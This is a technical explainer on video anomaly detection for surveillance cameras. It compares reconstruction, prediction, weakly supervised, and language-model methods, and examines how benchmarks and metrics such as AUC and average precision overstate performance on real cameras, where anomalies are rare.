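Some detectors learn only from normal footage. They rely on the assumption that a network trained to do a task on normal video will do it worse on anomalies (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Follow the Rules*). One such task is to compress a frame and rebuild it.

An autoencoder does this in two halves. The first half turns the frame's pixel numbers into a much shorter list, the code, and the second half rebuilds the frame from the code. The reconstruction error is

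e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of the frame's N pixel numbers and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. Training on footage of a footpath makes e small for people walking. If a van then drives along the path, the network should rebuild it badly, so the error can serve as the anomaly score.

Detecting anomalies by reconstruction error only works if the autoencoder's code is restrictive enough. Suppose each frame had two numbers, which were always equal in normal footage, as in (1, 1) or (3, 3). An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the shared value and rebuild every normal frame perfectly. For an anomalous frame (3, 1), the closest pair of equal numbers is (2, 2), so the mean squared error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. With a two-number code, the network can copy any frame exactly, so the anomaly's error is also 0.

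Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. A bicycle consists of edges, curves and shading that also occur in ordinary frames, so a network that encodes these accurately can rebuild a bicycle even if its training footage contained none. Training doesn't discourage this, because the footage has no anomalies that the network could learn to rebuild badly. Improving a network's reconstruction can therefore make it worse at detecting anomalies.

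Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, found this problem in an older method that rebuilds video from a dictionary of normal patterns. Its error was low for both the anomalous and normal parts of their videos. An autoencoder in the same test instead gave high anomaly scores to normal activity that was new to it. The test was hard for both methods because the videos came from many different places, so neither could learn what was normal for a single camera.

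Some developers make the network rebuild each frame from a limited set of stored normal features, so that it is less able to reproduce an anomaly such as a bicycle. Others train the network on artificial anomalies made by altering normal clips, although these may not resemble real ones.

### Predicting the next frame

Another approach is to predict a frame from the few before it. The network can't copy the frame it has to predict, because that frame isn't in its input. But it can copy the previous frame, which is nearly correct wherever nothing moves.

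A common way to turn the prediction error into a score starts with the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is

P = 10 log₁₀(1/e)

An error of 0.001 gives P = 30 and an error of 0.01 gives P = 20, so a lower value means a worse prediction. The anomaly score is then

s = 1 − (P − P_min)/(P_max − P_min)

where P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest values in the video. If P ranges from 20 to 40, a frame with P = 30 scores 0.5 and the worst-predicted frame scores 1.

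This scaling gives the worst-predicted frame of every video a score of 1, even if nothing unusual happens. The lowest and highest values are also unknown until the video ends, so a live system needs a fixed range from earlier footage.

Averaging the error over the whole frame can hide small events. If a thrown bottle covers 1% of the picture and the error there is 0.1, it adds only 0.001 to e, the same as a barely visible error across the whole picture. Scoring the frame by its worst patch avoids this. Anomalies can also be missed because they are easy to predict. For example, someone cycling at a steady speed through a pedestrian area moves more predictably than a toddler, even though only the cyclist is an anomaly.

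### Modelling objects and skeletons

A detector can measure the people and vehicles in a scene, instead of comparing pixels, and use a density model to estimate how common those measurements are. An object detector finds each person or vehicle, and an encoder or tracker supplies features x, such as appearance, size and speed. The system estimates the probability density p(x) from normal footage and uses −log p(x) as the anomaly score.

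Suppose the speeds of people on a footpath follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.3. Ignoring a constant, the anomaly score −log p(x) is z²/2, where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Someone walking at 1.7 metres per second scores 0.5, and a cyclist at 5 metres per second scores 72. A bell curve rarely fits data with hundreds of features, so many detectors instead measure how far a new example is from the most similar normal ones.

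A detector can learn that people use only one half of a lawn if its features include position. Developers may leave position out to make the detector work in more places, but then it can't learn patterns like this.

Skeleton-based detectors apply the same idea to the movement of joints. Some use a normalising flow, a reversible function f that converts joint positions over several frames into numbers that follow a standard bell curve. The density of a movement is then easy to calculate:

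log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here p_Z is the density of the bell curve, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the data. The footpath example is a simple flow, with f(x) = (x − 1.4)/0.3. A trained flow can represent much more complicated patterns, such as how the knees and hips move together when someone walks. A skeleton-based detector may flag running or falling, but not an abandoned bag or a van, because neither has a skeleton.

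All these methods need normal footage, ideally from the camera that will use the detector, and Zanella, Menapace and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection*, point out that someone has to check that the footage is normal. Most methods produce a score, and sometimes a map of where the error is, but don't explain the alarm. They need little computation compared with language models, and one dictionary method from 2013 already ran at 150 frames per second. In principle they can catch rare and scene-specific events, including ones nobody thought to list, but they cannot tell whether an event is harmful.

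### Learning from weak labels

Sultani and colleagues argued that nobody can collect footage of every kind of normal behaviour, and that a detector should learn from anomalies too. They trained theirs on 800 normal surveillance videos and 810 that contained one of 13 kinds of event, such as fighting, burglary or a road accident. Marking when each event began and ended would have taken a long time, so annotators labelled each training video only as normal or anomalous.

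The detector works as follows:

1. Divide each video into 32 segments of equal length.
2. Encode every 16 frames with C3D, an early 3D convolutional network, and average the results within each segment. This gives 4,096 numbers per segment.
3. Feed these numbers to a small three-layer network, which gives the segment a score between 0 and 1.
4. During training, compare the highest score in an anomalous video with the highest score in a normal one.

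The last step is a form of multiple-instance learning. A normal video contains no anomalous segments, while an anomalous video contains at least one, but nobody has marked which. The highest-scoring segment of the anomalous video is the best guess at where the event is, and that of the normal video is the most likely to cause a false alarm.

If aᵢ are the segments of the anomalous video, nᵢ those of the normal video and f the network's score, the loss is

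L = max(0, 1 − maxᵢ f(aᵢ) + maxᵢ f(nᵢ)) + λ₁ Σ (f(aᵢ) − f(aᵢ₊₁))² + λ₂ Σ f(aᵢ)

The first part is the ranking loss. If the top score is 0.7 in the anomalous video and 0.4 in the normal one, the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. If those scores were 0.9 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.2. It reaches 0 only if the top score is 1 in the anomalous video and 0 in the normal one.

The second part, the smoothness term, penalises sudden changes in score between neighbouring segments, since events rarely start and stop from one segment to the next. The third, the sparsity term, penalises high scores, because most of an anomalous video is usually uneventful. Suppose the anomalous video has only four segments, with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The squared differences between neighbouring scores add up to 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.53, and the scores themselves add up to 1.6.

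Sultani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00008, so the terms they weight add only about 0.00017 to the ranking loss of 0.7. With 32 segments, neither term can exceed 0.0026. The two terms improved the results slightly, but training depends almost entirely on the ranking loss.

### What the detector learns without times

The ranking loss directly adjusts the scores of only two segments at a time, the highest-scoring one in each video. The other scores change mainly because all segments share the same network. Sultani and colleagues tracked the scores in one training video. After 1,000 training steps, almost every segment had a high score. After 3,000, the scores of the normal segments had begun to fall, while those of the anomalous segments stayed high. The network had therefore learned roughly when the event happened, even though the labels didn't include timing.

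But the loss doesn't require the network to find the whole event. Suppose a fight lasts eight segments. If one scores 0.95 and the other seven score 0.05, the ranking loss is the same as if all eight scored 0.95, and the sparsity term is lower. *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (2019) makes a related criticism, that the loss doesn't account for videos that may contain several events and can easily lead a network to treat most segments as normal.

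The network can also reduce the loss by responding to anything that appears more often in anomalous videos than in normal ones. That could be the event itself, such as a punch, or something that goes with it, such as people running away or a police car arriving afterwards. If many robbery videos show a shop counter and few normal videos do, the counter could raise the score too. This is the same weakness as static bias in action recognition, but it is harder to notice with weak labels because nobody has marked which frames show the anomaly.

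Long segments can also make brief events harder to detect. The videos average 7,247 frames, so a typical segment lasts about 7.5 seconds at 30 fps and averages the features of about 14 clips. A half-second theft affects only one or two of those clips. In an hour-long recording, each segment would last almost two minutes.

The detector missed a burglar climbing through an office window at night because the scene was too dark, and it raised false alarms when insects flew in front of the camera. It also flagged a crowd gathered to watch a relay race, which was arguably unusual for the street but wasn't one of the events the detector was supposed to find.

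Weakly supervised detectors need many videos of incidents, but only one label per video. They output an anomaly score over time. Sultani and colleagues' scoring network has only about 2.1 million weights, so most of the computation goes into extracting the features. Weakly supervised detectors can catch the kinds of events labelled in their training videos and others that look similar. They cannot learn scene-specific rules without normal footage from the camera they monitor.

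What counts as an anomaly also changes with circumstances. *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* gives the example of going without a mask, which might be abnormal during a flu outbreak but normal otherwise. It presents a weakly supervised detector that takes the user's written definition of an anomaly as an extra input, so the user can change the definition without retraining the detector.

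### Asking a language model

A language model has already learned from ordinary text that people don't usually climb through office windows at night. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) writes the standard way to use this knowledge as two steps:

C = VLM(I), s = LLM(C)

A vision-language model writes a caption for a video frame, and a large language model uses the caption to give the frame an anomaly score. Neither model needs training on anomalies.

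Captions of single frames are unreliable, however. Zanella and colleagues show a shooting video in which a wrong caption led the language model to score a frame of the shooting as normal. Their method, LAVAD, adds several steps to reduce such errors:

1. A captioning model describes every frame.
2. An image-text encoder compares each frame with all the captions from the video and replaces the frame's caption with the best match. A fixed camera often films similar scenes many times, so a better caption may exist elsewhere in the video.
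3. The language model summarises the captions around each frame, which gives it some information about how the scene develops.
4. The language model chooses one of 11 scores from 0 to 1.
5. The system combines the scores of frames whose summaries best match the video around the frame.

With the example prompt, the language model has to rate the scene as a law enforcement agency would, from standard to suspicious. The prompt includes no particular crimes, so the rating depends on what the model classes as suspicious, with all the difficulties of judging purpose from appearance. The model also works only from text, so it can't recover a movement that the captions left out.

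LAVAD is slow. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a running time of 2.03 seconds per frame, with the summaries taking the largest share. Processing every frame of a one-minute video at 30 fps would therefore take about an hour. Processing one frame in 16 would take nearly four minutes, which is still too slow for a live camera. Steps 2 and 5 also search the whole video, so they suit recordings better than live footage.

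To save time, *Cerberus* (2025) uses a light image-text model to discard irrelevant frames, so a larger model examines only the rest. The larger model can't recover events that the filter discards. If the filter keeps 90% of real events and the larger model recognises 80% of those, the system catches 72%. *VADTree* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *EventVAD* (2025) split the video where one event seems to end and another begins, so the language model can judge a complete event.

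### Rules from normal examples

A language model's general knowledge doesn't include local rules. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-4V typically treated skateboarding as normal, although a campus might forbid it. Their method, AnomalyRuler, gives the language model examples of what is normal at a particular place.

The method starts with ten random frames from normal footage. A vision-language model describes the people and surroundings in each frame. From each description, GPT-4 writes rules for normal behaviour and then, by contrast, rules for anomalies. If people are walking, for example, "walking alone or with another person" becomes a normal rule, and riding a bicycle or skateboarding becomes an anomaly. GPT-4 then merges the ten sets of rules.

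To check a new video, the system describes each frame and searches the description for words associated with anomalies, such as "riding". It smooths the results over neighbouring frames so that a single bad description doesn't raise an alarm. A smaller language model then checks the description and the provisional answer against the rules. The system outputs a score and a reason, such as a person riding a bicycle, along with the rule this breaks.

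Ten frames give little information about how rare something is. If cyclists appear in 5% of frames, there is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that none of the ten shows one. The resulting rules could then forbid cycling even though it happens throughout the day.

The language model receives no anomalous frames, so it also makes up many of the rules for anomalies. One published set includes tampering with manhole covers, loitering around a rubbish bin and "yellow objects (when not commonly seen)". Some of the odder rules probably remain because the merging prompt is written to keep all the anomaly rules, but only the normal rules that occur frequently.

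The ten frames may also not be the only source of the rules. The published prompt names ShanghaiTech, the dataset used in that test, and GPT-4 may have learned from its training text which events the dataset treats as anomalies.

### Questions and rules from weak labels

A system can also learn the wording of its prompt from examples. *VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) starts with one broad question about suspicious or unusual people and objects. A vision-language model receives eight frames from each training video and uses the question to decide whether the video contains an anomaly. A second copy of the model receives the frames, the first copy's answers and the correct labels, and rewrites the questions. After many rounds, the system keeps the set of questions that gave the best results on validation videos.

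VERA therefore still needs training data. It uses the same kind of labels as Sultani and colleagues, but uses them to change the prompt instead of the model's weights. Papers use "training-free" and "weakly supervised" inconsistently for such methods. Gao and colleagues note that many methods classed as semi-supervised or weakly supervised use labels without training a model.

The five questions VERA learned from Sultani and colleagues' videos are still quite general. Three ask whether people, vehicles or objects are out of their usual place or behaving unusually. The fourth asks about visible damage or unusual movement, and the fifth asks about unusual sounds, although the model receives only still frames.

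To score a new video, VERA takes eight frames from each 10-second window and asks the model for a yes-or-no answer, recorded as 1 or 0. It then replaces each answer with a weighted average over similar windows. If three similar windows have answers of 1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new score is 0.7. This averaging raised frame-level AUC from 0.76 to 0.85, which means much of VERA's accuracy comes from comparing windows.

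VERA also multiplies the scores by a bell curve centred on the middle of the video. Ye and colleagues present this as a way to follow an event as it builds up and dies down. The curve helps if the people who cut the test videos left uneventful footage at each end, but live camera footage has no middle on which to centre it. The frames VERA uses are more than a second apart, so it can miss fast actions such as a punch.

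*Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning* (Leng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to learn written rules, using 100 weakly labelled videos per dataset. A vision-language model writes four different analyses of each video, and the system gives each a reward. A larger language model compares the high-reward and low-reward analyses, works out what the better ones did right, and adds, changes or deletes rules accordingly. The system keeps up to 30 general rules and a separate collection of rules for particular scenes, from which it retrieves the ten most relevant for each short window of a new video.

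The reward has three parts. The accuracy part is Yp + (1 − Y)(1 − p), where p is the anomaly score and Y is 1 for an anomalous video and 0 for a normal one. A score of 0.8 earns 0.8 if the video is anomalous and 0.2 if it is normal. The preference part rewards analyses that are closer to the scene's rule than to altered versions of it. The temporal part gives correct analyses a bonus if the model is more accurate with the frames in order than with them shuffled.

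The temporal part is meant to stop the system from learning rules that depend only on alarming details in single frames. Adding it to the accuracy part raised average precision on one dataset modestly, from 68.5% to 70.1%. Rules written by hand did about as well as rules learned from accuracy alone, so the main advantage of learning rules may be that people don't have to write them. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may cover rare scenes poorly if the training videos don't include such scenes.

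### Training-free methods from 2026

Several newer methods try to get better judgements from an unchanged model by structuring the task. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has the model make separate judgements about the environment, the objects and how the scene changes over time. *Cog-VADU* (2026) uses a single vision-language model with structured prompts to detect and explain anomalies, so the judgement doesn't depend entirely on captions passed to a second model.

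*Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) compares each video with a fixed vocabulary of eight types of public-safety event, so it detects listed events, though its developers didn't train it on any. *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) starts from the scores of another anomaly detector. The model first examines the frames with high scores, then uses its description of the event to correct the scores. This could remove a false alarm caused by an insect on the lens, but an event that scores low at the start may get little attention.

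The events these methods can detect depend on the text they receive. A general prompt covers events that most people would find strange or dangerous. Local rules have to come from the user or from examples of normal activity. A rule about the right half of a lawn, for example, is useless unless the model also outputs where people are standing.

### Training a model to explain and locate

Prompting can't give a model skills it lacks. *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026) first presents a training-free method that surveys the whole video before examining promising parts. To overcome this method's limits, it then trains a multimodal model to do the same search itself, using software tools.

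*Video Anomaly Detection and Explanation via Large Language Models* (2024) presents VAD-LLaMA, an early system of this kind. Its developers added a module for longer context and trained it in three phases to reduce the amount of detailed labelling needed. Later systems often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Vad-R1* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe what is visible before reasoning about whether it is anomalous. *VAU-R1* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to answering questions about anomalies and finding when they happen.

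VANGUARD, which Agarwal, Konwer and Shah (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Grounding*, introduce, also marks where the anomaly is. They train it in three stages:

1. A classifier learns to separate normal from anomalous clips using the features of an unchanged vision-language model.
2. The model learns to draw boxes around the relevant people and objects.
3. It learns to write out its reasoning.

The second stage uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large table of weights W fixed and trains two smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources, but the model still does all the original calculations when it runs.

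Few anomaly datasets contain written reasoning or boxes around objects, so VANGUARD learns from ones generated by other models. Qwen3-VL-4B turns people's descriptions of the events into step-by-step reasoning for each short clip, and GroundingDINO, which finds objects from a text description, provides the boxes. VANGUARD may learn the mistakes of both. Its explanations also imitate reasoning that Qwen3-VL-4B based on human descriptions, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the anomaly score depends on the same evidence.

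*Who Did What to Whom and Where Is It Grounded?* (2026) tested descriptions and locations together and found that models that wrote good captions had not always located the right people or objects. Models did worse on the people affected by an event. This matters because a guard who reads that one man has attacked another needs to know which man is the attacker. *Text-guided Fine-Grained Video Anomaly Understanding* (2025) tries to connect the explanation more closely to the location by first making a heat map of the anomaly, then using the marked region to produce the explanation.

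These models need more detailed training data than Sultani and colleagues' detector, and a large model has to process every clip. Explanations require further computation because the model generates them one token at a time. Ye and colleagues also argue that training a model on anomaly questions makes it worse at answering other questions, such as a guard's follow-up. But the models give the user a written explanation and a location instead of just a score.

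### Which events each kind can catch

The table applies the four approaches to some of the earlier examples, assuming the camera shows the event clearly and the detector works as intended.

| Event | Learns from normal video | Learns from weak labels | Language model, no anomaly training | Multimodal model trained on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectators fight in the audience | Yes, if fights are rare there | Yes, if the labels include fights | Yes | Yes |
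| Someone turns cartwheels across a station | Yes | Only if it resembles a labelled event | If the prompt asks for unusual behaviour | If its training or prompt covers unusual behaviour |
| Someone walks on the unused half of a lawn | Yes, if it uses position | No | Only with a local rule and a location | Only with a local rule and a location |
| Pedestrians often cross against the light | No | Only if the labels include it | If the prompt includes it | If its training or prompt includes it |

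A language model could also filter the alarms from a detector trained on the camera's own footage, keeping only those that matter. It would process only a small part of the video, but it couldn't recover events that the first detector missed.

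## How is anomaly detection scored, and what do the scores mean?

A detector's score depends on which events the test's makers labelled as anomalies. In some datasets, an anomaly is anything that does not appear in the normal training footage, even a dog on the pavement. In others, it is an event on a list of crimes and accidents. The score also depends on the measure used, and the usual one, frame-level AUC, leaves out much of what a security guard would want to know.

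### What counts as an anomaly in each dataset

The table's figures for the single-camera datasets Ped2, Avenue and Street Scene come from *Street Scene* (Ramachandra and Jones, 2019). The CHAD figures come from *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026), and most of the figures for UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and UBnormal come from Leng and colleagues.

| Dataset | What counts as an anomaly | Size | Scenes | Footage | Test labels |
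|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | bicycles, skaters and carts on a footpath | 4,560 frames, 23 events | 1 | real | time and place |
| CUHK Avenue | acts such as throwing a bag or skipping | 30,652 frames, 47 events | 1 | mostly staged | time and place |
| ShanghaiTech | activity missing from normal campus footage, such as cycling | 437 videos | 13 | recorded for research | time and place |
| Street Scene | activity missing from normal footage of one street | 203,257 frames, 205 events | 1 | real | a box around each event, followed from frame to frame |
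| UCF-Crime | 13 listed kinds of crime, accident and similar event | 1,900 videos, 128 hours | hundreds | real, from the web | time |
| XD-Violence | 6 listed kinds of violent event | 4,754 videos, 217 hours | many | films, web video and surveillance | time |
| UBnormal | events of different kinds from those in the training set | 543 videos, about 236,000 frames | 29 | computer-generated | time and place |
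| CHAD | unusual behaviour by people | 126,475 test frames, 190 events | 1 car park, several cameras | recorded for research | time |

Every anomaly in Ped2 is visible in a single frame, according to Ramachandra and Jones, so a detector can do well there without analysing movement. The anomalies in Street Scene depend much more on context. Jaywalking, cycling outside the bike lane and loitering make up 139 of its 205 events, and all three are ordinary actions that happen in the wrong place or last too long.

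Detection on UCF-Crime and XD-Violence is closer to action recognition, because the events come from a fixed list and the training videos include examples of them. A high score on either dataset is weak evidence that a detector would notice an event outside that list, such as a cyclist in the wrong lane.

### The best results so far

The next table gives some of the best recent results on UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, as percentages, grouped by type of training. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. Two of the newest entries are *MuST-VAD* (2026), which trains a detector on features from a vision-language model, and *VIDE* (2026), a training-free method.

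| Training | Detector and date | UCF-Crime, AUC | UCF-Crime, AP | XD-Violence, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | GS-MoE, 2025 | 91.6 | – | – |
| Weak labels | Ex-VAD, 2025 | 88.3 | – | 86.5 |
| Weak labels | MuST-VAD, August 2026 | 88.6 | 42.5 | – |
| Weak labels, used only to write rules | Leng and colleagues, 2026 | 86.6 | – | 74.1 |
| None on anomalies | Park and colleagues, October 2026 | 86.3 | – | 72.6 |
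| None on anomalies | VIDE, November 2026 | – | 43.3 | 86.8 |
| Written reasoning and boxes | VANGUARD, April 2026 | 94 (perhaps not per frame) | – | – |

The best training-free method now has about the same average precision (AP) as the weakly supervised methods in the table. More detailed labels still help. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GlanceVAD, trained with extra labels, reached an AUC of 93.7% on UCF-Crime and an AP of 89.2% on XD-Violence. The UCF-Crime test left out three of the 13 categories, so that score isn't strictly comparable with those in the table.

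VANGUARD's 94% may be a score for whole videos rather than for frames. Agarwal and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84%, which would be extraordinary for frames, since only 7.6% of UCF-Crime's test frames are anomalous and the best AP in the table is 43.3%. It would be unremarkable for whole videos, because nearly half of them contain an anomaly. *DUAL-VAD* (2025) lists an earlier detector with an AUC of 91.3% on whole UCF-Crime videos, so VANGUARD may lead the other rows only because its task was easier.

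Detectors that learn only from normal footage mostly use other datasets. Rashvand and colleagues tested three skeleton-based detectors of this kind. The best AUC was 86.6% on ShanghaiTech but only 57.0% on CHAD, and guessing would give 50% on either dataset.

### Comparing frames from different videos

Frame-level AUC compares anomalous frames with normal ones that usually come from different videos, so a detector can get a high AUC by giving high scores to every frame of the videos that contain anomalies. Suppose a test set has 1,000 normal frames, 300 of them in the same videos as the anomalies. A detector gives 0.8 to every frame of those videos and 0.2 to everything else. Each anomalous frame scores higher than 700 normal frames and ties with 300, so the AUC is (700 + 300/2)/1,000 = 0.85, although the scores don't locate the anomaly within a video.

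Real detectors get much of their score this way. *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) describes a test that replaces every frame's score with the average for its video. This change lowered the AUC of VadCLIP, a weakly supervised detector, only from 88.0% to 84.4% on UCF-Crime.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev instead compared anomalous frames only with normal frames from the same video, then averaged the results over the videos. This is closer to the task on a live camera, where the detector has to pick an event out of that camera's own footage. GS-MoE's AUC fell only from 91.6% to 86.8% on this measure, while that of DSANet, another weakly supervised detector, fell from 89.4% to 69.8%. A retrained version of a third, π-VAD, scored lower than DSANet on ordinary AUC (88.0%) but higher on within-video AUC (77.8%).

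Abdulaziz and Bondarev recommend keeping the usual AUC and reporting the within-video figure next to it. That seems right, because the within-video figure leaves out every video without an anomaly and so can't reveal false alarms on uneventful days.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev also found that UCF-Crime's test set is too small to confirm improvements of the size researchers usually report. It has over a million frames, but they come from only 290 videos, and frames from the same video are far from independent. They drew 290 videos at random with replacement, 1,000 times, and recalculated the AUCs each time. Among six detectors that used the same features, none of the 15 pairs differed reliably in ordinary AUC, while five did in within-video AUC. No difference of 0.4 to 0.5 points was reliable, yet researchers often claim that a new method is the best by about that much.

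A detector can also learn to associate particular places with anomalies. Liu and colleagues trained one on ShanghaiTech scenes that each contained only normal or only abnormal videos. Its AUC was 94.6% on new scenes. They then tested it on the training scenes, using abnormal videos from the formerly normal scenes and normal videos from the others, and its AUC was 16.4%, far worse than guessing. This setup was deliberately extreme, but UCF-Crime has a milder form of the problem because it doesn't pair normal and abnormal videos of the same scene.

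### People disagree about the labels

Liu and colleagues also collected four independent sets of time labels for the anomalous test videos in UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. Agreement was 0.51 for UCF-Crime and 0.68 for XD-Violence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators mostly agreed about when an event began but differed much more about when it ended, for example over whether the aftermath of an explosion counts as part of it.

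Some annotators saw no anomaly in at least 30% of the UCF-Crime videos originally labelled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary. A person taking a T-shirt off a rack might be a thief or a shop assistant, and the video often doesn't show which.

These disagreements affect the rankings. When scores were averaged over the four sets of labels, GlanceVAD's AUC on UCF-Crime fell from 93.7% to 90.6% and CLIP-TSA's rose from 90.0% to 91.3%, which put CLIP-TSA ahead.

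### Right place, right time

Frame-level AUC gives a detector full credit for a high score on an anomalous frame, even if it reacted to the wrong thing, such as a flag on the right of the picture while a man steals a bicycle on the left. An older "pixel-level" rule requires the detector to mark at least 40% of the anomalous pixels. Ramachandra and Jones point out that a detector can get round this rule by marking the whole frame whenever any pixel looks anomalous. This covers the real anomaly and adds no extra false alarms, because the rule counts at most one per frame.

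Two stricter proposed measures both depend on how much the detector's region overlaps the labelled one. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and it only has to reach 0.1.

- The region-based detection rate is the share of all labelled regions, over all frames, that the detector finds.
- The track-based detection rate is the share of events it finds, where finding an event means finding its region in at least 10% of the frames.

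Both are reported with the number of false regions per frame. When a single number is needed, Ramachandra and Jones suggest averaging the detection rate over all settings that produce up to one false region per frame. That limit is very lenient, because Street Scene runs at 15 fps, so one false region per frame is 54,000 an hour. Even 0.01 per frame is 540 an hour. A guard would see fewer separate alarms, because a shadow wrongly flagged for ten seconds counts 150 times.

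Timing has the same problem as place. Liu and colleagues took VadCLIP's scores within each anomalous event and rearranged them, first with the highest scores at the start and then with the highest at the end. AUC stayed at 90.0% and AP at 48.6% both times, though a guard would much rather have the early alarm. Their alternative, latency-aware average precision, gives a detection the credit

s = 1/(1 + exp(7(2Δ − 1)))

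where Δ is how far through the event it comes, from 0 to 1. A detection a quarter of the way through earns 0.97, one at the halfway point 0.5, and one at three quarters 0.03. On this measure, VadCLIP scored 0.78 with the early scores and 0.68 with the late ones. MGFN, which had the lowest AUC of the detectors they tested on UCF-Crime, had the best latency-aware score of the weakly supervised ones.

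### Counting events

A guard responds to incidents, so it matters how many incidents a detector catches and how many alarms it raises. Rashvand and colleagues joined consecutive frames that scored above a threshold into a single alarm, then matched alarms with labelled events by overlap in time. They chose the threshold at which the share of anomalous frames missed equals the share of normal frames flagged.

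On ShanghaiTech, the detector with an AUC of 86.6% found 86 of the 121 events with an overlap of at least 0.5. It raised 170 alarms, about half of them wrong. On CHAD, where the required overlap was only 0.2, the detector SPARTA found 126 of 190 events and raised 480 alarms. CHAD's test footage lasts about 70 minutes at 30 fps, so the 354 unmatched alarms amount to roughly 300 an hour.

Some of those false alarms are probably pieces of real events. A score that hovers around the threshold can split one fight into several short alarms, only one of which can be matched to the fight. Smoothing the scores raised SPARTA's precision slightly, from 26% to 28%. A detector that Rashvand and colleagues designed to score whole stretches of video reached 40%, with slightly higher recall.

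### Average precision depends on how rare anomalies are

Average precision (AP) is a better guide to false alarms than AUC when anomalies are rare. In the earlier five-frame example, the anomalous frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and the normal ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. As the threshold falls, precision is 1/1 when the first anomalous frame is flagged and 2/3 when the second is, so AP is their average, 0.83. If there were ten copies of each normal frame, AUC would still be 0.83, because the share of pairs ranked correctly wouldn't change. But ten normal frames would be flagged before the second anomalous one, so precision there would be 2/12 and AP would fall to 0.58.

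This explains how MuST-VAD can have an AUC of 88.6% but an AP of only 42.5% on UCF-Crime. AP can also show improvements that barely change AUC. One round of MuST-VAD's extra training raised AP by 5.2 points but AUC by only 0.5 points.

However, AP scores from different datasets aren't comparable, because random scores give an AP equal to the share of anomalous frames, which is about 8% on UCF-Crime and 23% on XD-Violence. VIDE's AP of 43.3% on UCF-Crime and 86.8% on XD-Violence therefore doesn't mean that it detects violence twice as well as crime. AUC doesn't have this problem, which is a fair reason to keep reporting it.

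### One camera, one day

Anomalies are far rarer on a real camera than in any of these test sets. Suppose a detector classifies video in three-second clips, or 28,800 clips per camera per day. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal clips, it raises about 288 false alarms a day, or 12 an hour. A guard watching 50 such cameras would get one every six seconds.

Suppose also that one clip that day shows a real event, and that the detector catches 80% of such events. On average it raises 0.8 correct alarms and 288 false ones a day, so only about 0.3% of its alarms are correct (0.8/(0.8 + 288)).

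Bayes' rule gives the general version:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

r is recall, f is the false-positive rate (the share of normal clips that raise an alarm), and π is the share of clips that show a real event. In the table, r stays at 80% and f at 1%, and only π changes. The first three values of π are the shares of anomalous frames in the test sets.

| Where | Share anomalous | Precision |
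|---|---|---|
| UBnormal | 53.8% | 98.9% |
| XD-Violence | 22.7% | 95.9% |
| UCF-Crime | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| One camera with one event a day | 0.0035% | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row, so precision measured on a test set full of anomalies doesn't apply to a camera that rarely records one.

*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, had a precision of 95.7%, a recall of 63.6% and an accuracy of 78.2% on clips from UCF-Crime. These scores are consistent with a test set of 140 anomalous and 112 normal clips, with 89 correct alarms and 4 false ones, which is a false alarm rate of 3.6% on normal clips. At that rate, a camera with one anomalous event a day would raise over 1,000 false alarms daily, and about 1 alarm in 1,600 would be correct. Four errors are too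 few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a quarter of it would produce more than 250 false alarms a day.

The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because it treats each flagged clip as a separate alarm. False alarms tend to come in runs, for example while a branch blows in front of the lens. If the 288 false clips came in runs of 12 and the system merged each run into one alarm, the guard would get 24 false alarms a day, and about 3% of alarms would be right.

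The false-positive rate measured on a test set may be optimistic, because the rate can be much higher in some places. Liu and colleagues took still frames from UCF-Crime's anomalous training videos and used a video generator to make 100 clips of people behaving normally in the same scenes. PEL4VAD, a weakly supervised detector, wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal footage in the ordinary test but 56% in the generated clips. UR-DMU, another weakly supervised detector, wrongly flagged 1.1% and 18%. Flaws in the generated video may account for part of the increase.

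With one event a day and 80% recall, a detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 36,000 normal three-second clips if half its alarms are to be right. UCF-Crime's test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. Its normal frames add up to about 9.5 hours at 30 fps, or some 11,400 clips, so a detector could raise no false alarms on them and still raise several a day on a real camera.

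## Do anomaly detectors work on a new camera?

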